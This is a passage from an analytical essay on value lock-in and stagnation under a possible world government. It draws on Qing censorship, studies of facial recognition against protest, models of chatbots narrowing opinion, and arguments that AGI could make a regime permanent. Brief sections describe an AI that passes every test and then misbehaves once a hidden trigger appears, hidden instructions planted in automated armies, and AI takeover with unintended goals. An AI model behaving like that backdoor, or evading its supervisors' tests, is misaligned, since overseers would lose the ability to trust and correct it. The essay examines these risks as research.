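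This design could mislead if persecution struck places that were about to decline anyway. Xue and Koyama argue that chance played a large part in where it struck, because the emperor decided every case personally and his reactions were hard to predict. One writer died for a line of verse about a "clear wind", since the word for "clear" is also the dynasty's name. The emperor spared another writer who used the same phrase, remarking that it was common in poetry.

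Some effects may have lasted much longer. People in the affected districts trust others less today and take less interest in politics. Those who reached school age in the early twentieth century, when villages organised their own schools, were about 5 percentage points less likely to be able to read. The gap was much smaller for people schooled after the state took over education in the 1930s, and it returned when the Cultural Revolution made schooling local again. This pattern fits a loss of cooperation better than a general lack of schooling. *The Literary Inquisition* (2015), an earlier study by Koyama and Xue, also found that fewer people sat the civil service examinations after persecutions. The results for modern attitudes are less certain than those for charities, because many other events in China over two centuries could have affected those attitudes.

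The persecutions peaked under Qianlong, in a time of exceptional peace. Xue and Koyama argue that a strong ruler whose subjects consider him illegitimate can use persecution to show that rebellion would fail, because investigating writers across a whole empire takes a capable administration. By this reasoning, a world government that came to power by conquest might persecute people even if nobody was organising against it.

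Qianlong also ordered a huge collection of China's literature, the *Siku Quanshu*, and his officials searched for disloyal books as they gathered material for it. According to a library record at Texas A&M International University, they burned or banned an estimated 3,100 works in some 150,000 copies, including a few on science and technology. In *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship*, Bai, Jia and Yang (2024) studied the aftermath using data on more than 161,000 books from the 1660s to the 1940s. Publication in the more heavily censored subjects fell significantly for about seventy years. It recovered from the 1840s, when political upheaval weakened the state. UC San Diego reports that writers and publishers then returned to topics that had been too sensitive before.

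Seven decades is long enough for everyone who remembered the earlier freedom to die, so this looks like value ossification. It was not value lock-in, because people returned to the suppressed subjects. But they did so after Britain had defeated the Qing and while the dynasty was fighting rebels at home, so the study can't show how long the suppression would have lasted under a government that stayed strong.

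### Whether dissenters had anywhere to go

Galileo could find a printer in Leiden, but most Qing writers had no comparable option. Jinshi Dangui lived through the Manchu conquest, joined a monastery, and died in 1680. His work was still not safe in 1775, when Qianlong's officials began an empire-wide investigation of him. Lin, in *Into Buddhism, Yet Hardly an Escape*, describes how the investigation damaged a major monastic community in Canton and an old military family.

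People and books could sometimes escape Qing control abroad. The scholar Zhu Shunshui, who refused to accept Manchu rule, settled in Japan in 1659 and became an adviser to the lord of Mito. His teaching influenced Japanese politics more than Chinese politics. Song Yingxing's illustrated encyclopedia of technology, published in 1637, almost disappeared in China under the Qing, but twentieth-century Chinese scholars recovered it from a Japanese edition.

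No study has directly tested whether suppression works better when people can't leave. The Italian research counts publications per scholar and the Chinese research counts charities and books by subject, so the results can't be compared to see which government suppressed ideas more successfully. A nearby refuge also does not necessarily protect a country's own intellectual life. Publications fell even more steeply in Spain and Portugal than in Italy, although Spanish and Portuguese scholars lived close to France and not far from the Dutch Republic. Blasutto and de la Croix note that Spain enforced its censorship thoroughly, while most other countries outside Italy did not.

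Foreign refuges made more difference to the ideas themselves. Astronomy and mathematics suffered in Italy but continued in London, Paris and Leiden, and Italians could later learn what they had missed. In China, people could not take up many forbidden subjects until the state lost control. People under a single global order would face the same wait, with no foreign city like Leiden to print their books and no foreign country like Japan to preserve them, unless some part of the order could refuse to enforce the ban.

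## Data and simulations on AI, political control and opinion

Qianlong's officials had to read books to find disloyal authors. Facial recognition and language models make that kind of search much less work, and governments and the public already use them widely. The resulting data bear on two steps in the argument: whether AI helps a government prevent unrest without slowing innovation, and whether it narrows what people believe.

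### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases of facial recognition, and compared these with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. In the three months after unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area), the local police bought more facial recognition. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Police forces that bought the technology later hired fewer people and gave a larger share of the recruits desk jobs.

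It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the most AI where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. When people were protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. They then tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

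Each additional standard deviation of police AI (roughly the typical gap between a prefecture and the average) reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half when AI and cameras were counted together. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run cities buying more technology. But the purchases were not random, even if the weather was, and the main estimate is only borderline statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

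*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports a similar pattern across 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras, which the researchers located in 8.2 million street-view images. Cameras alone did not reliably reduce a city's total number of protests. They discouraged protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. The paper attributes the inconsistent results of earlier research partly to treating cameras and facial recognition software as one thing.

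The paper's explanation is that people adapt to cameras they can see, while software lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. If so, AI makes it more dangerous to act first, and Hume thought acting first was the difficulty for discontented provinces in a large state. The citywide result is only an association, though, and cities that buy the software may also repress people in other ways.

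Both studies concern facial recognition, and the 2023 data end before chatbots became common. Current AI agents can do far more than match faces, so the older estimates may be too low for a government that uses these agents, though protesters also have better AI now.

### What police contracts did for innovation

Beraja and colleagues also studied suppliers whose first government contract came from the police in a prefecture that had just had unusually high unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, although exporters remained rare.

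Police contracts led to more new software than contracts from other public bodies in equally troubled places, so government money and connections are not the whole explanation. Beraja and colleagues suggest that police data helped, because firms can use what they learn from the data in other products. They found no sign that firms without contracts did worse as a result.

This challenges the view that entrenched rule must halt technical progress. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, γ measures how much an innovation erodes a ruler's advantage, and they assumed it is never below 1. Facial recognition seems to increase the advantage, which would put γ below 1. Any ruler with an incumbency advantage, however insecure, would then meet their condition for innovating, because he would gain both revenue and safety. A world government could have the same reason to pay for some kinds of AI, even if it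 banned technologies that threatened it.

The extent of this effect is less clear. Beraja and colleagues say that most of the new products were small inventions, and that they could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew resources away from other fields. They also don't claim that repression is the main source of China's success in AI. The firms had foreign customers and competitors, which firms in a single global order would not have.

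The demand could also fade. Unrest prompted these purchases, and a government whose AI had ended unrest would have less reason to keep buying better versions. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which control and innovation strengthen each other, but their seven years of data come from a country that still had plenty of protests, so the data can't show what would happen once AI had ended unrest.

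### Models that learn from their users

A government that can prevent protests may still rule people who privately disagree with it, as the Soviet government did. AI could also affect what people think, even if nobody intends it to. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. Suppose many people tell a chatbot that a shrinking population is bad for the young, and its developer trains the next version on those conversations. The new version repeats the view with more confidence. Its users take this as independent confirmation, although the chatbot learned the view from them. They become more certain, and the next version is trained on what they say.

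In their mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate some quantity. Each person keeps making honest but imprecise observations and also consults one AI, which learns from everyone. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1.

A trust of 1 means treating someone else's belief as equally reliable as one's own. With 100 people and a trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Each round trip from the people to the AI and back then multiplies the weight of old evidence by four, so it increasingly outweighs new observations. With a trust of 0.05, the product is 0.25 and the repeated evidence fades.

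Qiu and colleagues point out that an AI's trust in each person tends to shrink as the group grows, so the formula does not necessarily mean that a group of a billion users will go wrong. Suppose the AI gives all its users together the weight of a single informant. Its trust in each person is then one divided by the number of people, and the product in the formula equals each person's trust in the AI. The group then goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than themselves, which is possible but is a much stronger condition than the example with 100 people suggests.

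Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority whom they consulted. The authority based its opinions on theirs. They discussed four questions from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Real people would probably converge less neatly. The simulated people were copies of one model, so they may have shared its tendencies, and they received no new evidence about the questions they debated.

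### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

To get evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with broad topics at the top. Their main measure of diversity depends on how far up the tree two randomly chosen concepts first meet. The score ranges from 0, when the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. If the tree holds a million concepts and every pair first meets in a branch of a thousand concepts, the score is 0.5.

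They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. The results for version changes were more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three of the site's switches to a new version for which the data allowed a test.

A sudden change in the trend is better evidence than a gradual decline, since most other influences on users change gradually. But three dates are very few, and a new version might attract different tasks because it is better at them. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and say they are unsure why the drops occurred.

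People's chatbot messages are also a poor guide to their values. Someone who used to ask about abortion and now asks only for help with spreadsheets may hold the same views on abortion as before.

### Convergence on values that suit few people

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Three forces pull on a person's values: what would suit their circumstances, what their friends value, and the assistant's estimate of what they have valued so far, which it updates gradually.

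One of their theorems shows that when communities have different needs and social influence becomes much stronger than what people learn from their own circumstances, everyone's values converge on the average of what would suit each person. If values at +1 suit one community and values at −1 suit another of the same size, both end up at 0, which suits neither. The loss is larger when the communities' needs are further apart.

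AI does not cause this convergence. While circumstances stay the same, each assistant eventually catches up with its user and stops pulling. In an extension of the model, however, the developer gives every assistant the same fixed values, and AI then has a similar effect. With developer values at 0 and two equal communities, the first settles at

learning / (learning + developer's pull + 2 × social influence),

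and the other at the same distance below zero. If learning and the developer's pull are both 0.05 and the communities have no contact at all, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5, halfway to uniformity. Several developers with different values would pull people towards several different points. A world authority could require every assistant to have the same ones.

### How alike different models are

Competing developers preserve variety only if their models differ. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. For the 25 models they describe in detail, answers from two different models to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come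 from rival companies in China and the United States, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other whoever writes them. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this baseline, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

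Newer models still often give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the instructions reliably produced more varied answers, although most users probably don't think to ask for them.

Neither study compared the models with people, who may use river metaphors just as often. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues that did. The preferences of its 15,000 participants, from five countries, varied substantially more than the answers of various language models. Preferences are closer to values than metaphors are, but the survey describes what the models say, not what happens to people who use them for years.

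### Slower change and permanent values

People can hold similar opinions and still change them easily. Nearly all doctors may recommend the same drug, then drop it within months of a trial with bad results. Diverse opinions can also be rigid, since two hostile churches may divide a country for centuries without either changing its creed. A fall in diversity is therefore at most a warning sign of value ossification, and a test for ossification would have to measure how people respond when conditions or arguments change.

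Tomašev and colleagues study this in their model by letting circumstances drift. Because the assistant remembers older values, it holds its user back. Without social influence, the user's lag behind events, in time steps, is

(1 / learning) × (1 + assistant's pull / assistant's updating speed).

They then let people's values affect circumstances too, as when voters shape laws. People who change slowly now slow down their institutions, which gives them less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". The table uses their default values for learning (0.05) and the assistant's updating speed (0.1), and assumes that institutions respond to people at the same rate as people learn:

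| Assistant's pull | Lag when circumstances change independently | Pace of change when institutions follow people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 1/2 of the outside pace |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 100 steps | 1/6 |

The stagnation is in norms and institutions, not in technology, which the model treats as one of the outside forces that keep changing society. An assistant that updates faster does much less harm. At a pull of 0.1, quadrupling its updating speed cuts the lag from 40 steps to 25.

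In the basic model by Tomašev and colleagues, values change slowly but don't become fixed, although they describe their results as showing a risk of value lock-in. They prove that the effects of any single shock eventually fade, however strong the assistant's pull is. Lock-in would be more likely if somebody deliberately built an AGI to preserve particular values.

The model also leaves out births and deaths. Young people might change faster than their parents because an assistant would have no history of them to remember. The model assumes that keeping up with circumstances is good, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant loyal to older values could protect people when a society starts to abandon human rights.

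AI can also weaken long-held beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, cited by Tomašev and colleagues, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Today, a company or a group of volunteers can build a model to dispute the leading models' answers. But an authority that controlled every AI assistant in the world could choose which beliefs to challenge.

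## How AI could remove the forces that ended past regimes

No single authority today controls all the world's AI assistants or governs all its countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes two ways in which very fast AI-driven progress could make a global government more likely. One country or coalition might become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined and so govern it in practice. Or the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions so that they can manage the new technology and avoid racing one another to build it.

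### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why AGI might change this. With AGI and capable robots, an economy could spend its output on making more AI and robot workers, which would produce the output to make still more. Growth would speed up as an economy got bigger, so the largest economy would grow fastest.

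In the essay's simplest model, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches this size after *t* years, where *k* is a constant:

*Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Suppose two blocs neither trade with nor learn from each other, and each bloc's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. One starts with 60% of world output and initially grows at 3% a year, and the other starts with 40% and initially grows at 2%. The larger bloc has 69% of world output after 20 years, 86% after 30 and 98% after 33. A few months later the formula gives it infinite output, so actual growth would have to fall below the formula's rate before then, but by that time the larger bloc's lead could be decisive.

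The leader needs more than half of world output for this to work. If the United States, which has about a quarter, cut itself off, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Forethought points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

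Copying is a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so American AI companies could earn a lot by telling a German factory how to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

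Such a coalition would not be a single global order, since its members could still turn against each other. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A larger economy also doesn't guarantee that smaller countries will obey. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

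AI capability is already concentrated in a few countries and companies. *Geopolitics of AI* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the United States and China far ahead of every other country. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG based partly on Epoch AI's data, gives the United States about 75% of the computing power for frontier AI and China about 15%. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these companies compete with one another, and Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably isn't used for frontier AI.

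### What would keep competition going

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi examines what could end competition. He worries about an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them on the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory.

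Assadi finds three conditions that could each stop this kind of competition:

- **World government:** one authority could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants in the long run.
- **Strong coordination:** independent states could agree to do the same and keep to the agreement.
- **Strong defensive advantage:** if defence were much easier than attack, each group could ignore its rivals and live as it liked.

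He doubts that competition would end without any of them. On that assumption, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi gives no numbers. Someone who put these at 70%, 80% and 80% would have to accept at least a 45% chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside extinction or an AI takeover. The chance could be higher because a world government might decide not to restrain competition, or might collapse.

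The external pressure that counters stagnation could disappear even without a single global order, since strong defences might leave many separate societies that nobody could conquer, like the Andaman Islanders before ships could reach them. Even if competition survives, it may keep values changing without improving them.

Agreement between states is difficult partly because no state can reliably bind itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, can withhold help with nuclear power from a country that seeks a bomb, but it can't use force. AI might help states bind themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could build automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty between them, and Assadi discusses robots that rivals would build jointly to enforce one.

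Each side would then have to trust the shared software. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how hard this could be. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection code that looked sound to expert readers but gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

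### The argument for lock-in

Many empires faced no serious rival for a time and still fell. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that an order built with AGI could avoid this. They claim that AGI would make three things possible:

1. People could preserve a detailed record of their values without losing any information.
2. They could build institutions, staffed by AI, that would competently and faithfully act on those values.
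3. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could prevent anything from disrupting it for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

They think the claims about preserving values and preventing disruption are solid, but are less sure that AI institutions would stay faithful. They are most confident that an order could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely.

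Writing preserves values poorly. The Bible, for example, contains too little detail for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought about a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues think people could instead store whole minds, either digital copies of human brains or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with a regime's founders. A later generation could start up a stored mind, describe a problem and ask for a ruling.

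Digital storage also makes it possible to correct random errors. Suppose an archive keeps three copies of a record, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted during a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least two become corrupted is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

If the archive compares its three copies every year and replaces any that differs from the other two, a wrong majority should appear about once in 3,400 years. With eleven copies, this should happen less than once in two billion years. Regular repair is essential, because after 69 years without it, each copy would have a 50% chance of being corrupted, as would the majority.

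All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a shared flaw, such as a faulty software update that damages every copy in the same way:

| Copies | Yearly chance of a corrupted majority, independent errors only | With a shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | 0.10% |

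Extra copies soon stop helping, and the archive can be expected to fail about once in a thousand years however many it keeps. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that only small hardware faults can fairly be assumed independent. For larger accidents, they propose spreading the copies around the world, so that an earthquake can destroy only a few. This doesn't protect against a flaw in the design, because an AI that misunderstands "freedom" will misunderstand it in every location. Error correction doesn't help either, since it preserves any mistake that was in the original.

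Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. At that rate, civilisation would have roughly a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. AI institutions should be more likely to survive, since they would not need crops and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocked the Sun.

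### Four ways in which regimes used to end

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that made past governments unstable, and explain how each might stop mattering.

**Foreign intervention** ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreign examples can also weaken a regime, as comparison with the West probably did in the Soviet Union. A world government would face neither danger, but AGI would remove these dangers only indirectly, by making such a government possible. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky suggests that technology would have more difficulty eliminating competition between societies than ageing, disasters or disorder at home.

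**Ageing and death** eventually remove every ruler and gradually change who votes in a democracy. Forethought illustrates what an ageless ruler could do by imagining that Stalin trained an AGI to imitate him closely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Even without immortal rulers, a regime could design new AI citizens, and perhaps children, to share its values, and would then hardly need to watch them.

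There is some evidence that ageing has mattered less than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if ageing had not existed. But the benefit of removing one danger depends on which others remain. Suppose a ruler has an 8% chance each year of falling to a coup or a war and a 2% chance of dying or growing too frail to rule. He can expect to rule for about 10 years. Ending ageing alone raises this to 12.5 years, while ending coups and wars alone raises it to 50. If AI ended all of these dangers, he would rule indefinitely in this example.

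**Technological and social change** can favour new values. Farming made large settlements possible and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Such change would stop if people had invented every important technology. Finnveden and colleagues think it could lose its political effect much sooner, because a group that controlled most of the world's AI workers would be too far ahead for an invention to put a weak rival in power. That seems reasonable for military and industrial inventions, but less convincing for new ideas that persuade the rulers themselves.

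**Internal rebellion** succeeds when a regime's essential supporters join in or stand aside, or when the rebels can defeat them. Soldiers who disliked Selim III's reforms deposed him, which an army of loyal machines would not have done. If AI also ran the power stations and farms, a general strike would achieve little.

Using AI to watch everyone would be expensive now, but might soon become affordable. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that was probably comparable to a human brain's. Renting that much for each of eight billion people would have cost around $700 trillion a year, several times the world's total output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion a year, and AGI would probably have made the world much richer by then. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone this closely. It might only have to stop people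 from acquiring extremely destructive weapons, building a rival power or escaping into space.

Automated armies could also make some coups easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that hackers might seize such an army, or that insiders might hide instructions in its software. A few programmers could then do what once required many officers to cooperate. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure about cybersecurity, since one successful attack could do more damage in a highly centralised world than in a divided one.

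### Whether AI would stay faithful

All of this requires AGI that reliably pursues the goals its builders choose. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that researchers have no agreed solution to this problem. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of it. The AI would only need to be human-level, and a regime without rivals could use slow and costly safety methods because nobody could overtake it with a faster but less reliable system. If nobody solves the problem in time, the likely result is rule by AI with goals nobody intended, which could be just as permanent.

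An AI that starts out faithful might still develop different goals as it learns about a changing world. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AGI's values may be too. If so, engineers could not keep its goals in a separate file and protect them while the rest of the system learned. Learning might then slowly change the goals, and error correction would not prevent this, because every step of the learning would be working correctly.

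Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could keep resetting its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start several copies of the original, describe the situation differently to each and let them discuss it. If they disagreed because of the order in which they heard the arguments, something other than their values was probably affecting them. This would catch many accidental changes. But the original would need to learn a lot before it could judge a world a thousand years later, and whoever chose what to tell it could influence its answer.

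Written principles have a related weakness, because somebody must interpret them. Suppose the founders require that citizens make all major decisions democratically, and digital people later become citizens. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a rule of one vote for each AI would give most power to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest. The founders' text might not say whether that was democracy. A stored mind could answer, but if the founders had disagreed with one another about it, there would be no original meaning to recover.

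When the judges can't agree, Finnveden and colleagues think a sufficiently cautious institution could choose a safe compromise and avoid the subject in future. In an extreme case, it could stop all philosophical work that might change anyone's values, and then stop technological progress too. Even incoherent values could therefore survive, as long as nobody examined them closely. Stopping such work is probably the most reliable way to prevent drift, but it also means that value lock-in leads directly to stagnation.

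Replacing old AI with better AI is also risky. If each replacement had a 99% chance of keeping the original values, those values would have only about a 61% chance of surviving fifty replacements. Supervisors could catch some failures through testing, but an AI might pass every test and behave badly afterwards. For example, it might behave well until it sees the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. Supervisors couldn't trigger the bad behavior in a test because they can't find those factors, but the AI could check them instantly.

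Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new AI system only slightly more capable than the ones that test it, and studying its internal workings directly. A regime could also refuse to improve its AI. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid, but they admit they can't rule out every source of it.

### Whether anyone would choose lock-in

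Finnveden and colleagues say they mainly argue that lock-in is feasible, which does not show that it will happen. They accept that there may be almost nobody who wants to build an institution that its founders could never change. Rulers who disagreed about values would also struggle to agree on what to lock in.

A world government could become permanent without anyone choosing permanence at the start. Forethought describes one that secures itself for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Ten such terms would last 10,230 years. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each term, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. A government that faced the same 10% risk every ten years would have practically no chance of lasting that long. The example assumes that each term is twice as long as the last but no more dangerous. That is a lot to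 assume, but technology that steadily made rulers safer could make it true.

Rulers might also want stability just to stay alive and in office. If AI compressed a century of upheaval into a few years, they might need very strong protection to do so for a normal lifetime, and making that protection last longer might then take little extra effort. People with better motives might want stability too, such as a democrat who thinks it reckless to leave open the chance that fascists would someday take over.

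Karnofsky adds that time favours lock-in, because an open society can lock itself in during any year and can't reopen afterwards. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% a year, an open world would have less than a 1% chance of staying open for 5,000 years. But if the annual chance started at 0.1% and fell steadily by half every century, the total chance of lock-in would be only about 13%, however long the world lasted. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that a world in which lock-in has become permanently unlikely must already have made at least one of its features stable.

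### Fixed values with advancing technology

An order that locked in its values could keep inventing. Some goals require better technology. For example, a regime that wanted its religion to last for trillions of years would eventually have to leave Earth, because the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues think purely technological progress is unlikely to change an institution's values. They suggest that some copies of an AI could study a problem in depth while other copies, which had spent much less time on it, approved or rejected each new design.

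Some kinds of research would threaten the order's values more than others. A regime might rely on an older type of AI because that AI's goals were especially stable, which would give the regime a reason to ban anything more capable. New technology, such as digital people, can also raise moral questions that the founders never considered. So progress might continue in most fields but stop in AI research and moral philosophy. Since AI would probably do most of the inventing, a ban on better AI could slow progress in other fields too.

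The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks a global totalitarian state might prefer to stagnate, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. The rule is less attractive to rulers who want longer lives, more wealth, or protection from asteroids.

### Locking in the freedom to revise

The same methods could protect a procedure for changing values instead of the values themselves. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. AI police could prevent coups, for example, but obey any government that won a fair election, so people could still change the system by voting.

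Part of the procedure would have to be permanent. If a majority could vote to abolish elections, one bad election might end the freedom of everyone who came later. Germany's constitution already forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. A similar ban, permanently enforced by AI, would be much harder to evade, but it would also fix the founders' idea of a fair election and of who may vote. If they wrongly excluded some people from voting, those people might have no way to correct the mistake.

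A right to revise also has little effect if nobody wants to use it. If rulers designed their citizens to agree, those citizens would vote the same way every time. AI assistants could weaken dissent more gently by narrowing the range of opinion. The society's values might then never change, even with fair elections and faultless enforcement.

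## Whether one order would stagnate, and how it could stay open to change

Fair elections can't do much for an order whose laws have become too tangled to change. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson worries that this could happen to a world government. He argues that industries and ecosystems keep accumulating innovations, while single firms, legal codes and computer programs tend to become harder to change as they age. A world government might be more like a firm than an industry, though he leaves the question open.

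### Testing the idea of rot

Hanson's clearest example is software. Programmers in a hurry often let one part of a program depend directly on another. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs that could become linked, and one with 100 parts has 4,950, so as a program grows, each change becomes more likely to break something elsewhere. Programmers can tidy up the structure for a while, but Hanson says owners almost always end up replacing large systems with new ones written from scratch.

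This kind of rot can occur without a selfish interest group. Even honest officials might struggle to change a pension rule that has come to affect taxes, migration and hospital budgets on every continent. Because the problem is the difficulty of making changes, AI could help by tracing the effects of each rule and drafting simpler ones. Hanson's legal example is also fairly hopeful, because the reform did not require conquest. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian had scholars condense the accumulated Roman law.

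The evidence on firms is mixed. Hanson cites research showing that older firms grow more slowly, but also that a firm's chance of dying doesn't depend on its age. Even if old firms slow down, the economy doesn't have to if new firms can replace them, and a world government could allow that. He also cites work on how innovation suffers when a handful of firms dominate an industry. Two of those papers concern an "inverted U", in which very intense competition also reduces innovation, so they support having some competitors rather than as many as possible.

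For empires there is now a formula. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fit one curve to the territory of fourteen empires. If *t* is the number of years since an empire's peak, its territory grows each year at the rate

*r*(1 − e^(α*t*)).

The term e^(α*t*) stands for the burden of administration. The empire expands while this term is below 1, before the peak, and shrinks once it exceeds 1. For Britain α is about 7% a year, so the burden doubles every decade. Roman and colleagues point out that Britain's Colonial Service grew at a similar rate, from roughly 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

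I don't think this tells us much about a world government. The burden in the formula grows with time alone, whatever the empire's size, so the formula assumes decline instead of explaining it. Every empire in the sample fell, and four of them, including Nazi Germany and Napoleonic France, fell to foreign armies. Roman and colleagues also smoothed away sudden losses as probable quirks of record-keeping, including the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, even though Brazil became independent in 1822.

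The survival study by Scheffer and colleagues is better evidence that states age, because it covers hundreds of states and doesn't assume that they do. But it doesn't show that decay is inevitable. Tim Lenton, a co-author, told Washington State University that some societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so.

### Fewer cultures, weaker correction

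Hanson's more original worry is about norms. In Nothing Human's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he argues that competition between whole cultures used to remove harmful ones. He says that in 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures living close to starvation. A village that adopted a ruinous marriage custom might die out, and its neighbours would take over the land. Today there are perhaps a hundred or two national cultures, and their elites increasingly think alike. Wealth and peace protect these cultures from the consequences of their mistakes. Norms also go out of date sooner, because the world economy now doubles in under 20 years instead of about a thousand. Activists also change norms deliberately.

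Suppose a harmful norm has a 20% chance of taking hold in any one culture. If five cultures choose independently, the chance that all five adopt it is about 0.03%, and any that don't can outgrow the others or set an example. If the world has only one culture, there is a 20% chance that everyone adopts the norm, with no other culture to copy. But five cultures whose elites read the same books don't choose independently, which is why Hanson thinks the problem has already begun without a world government.

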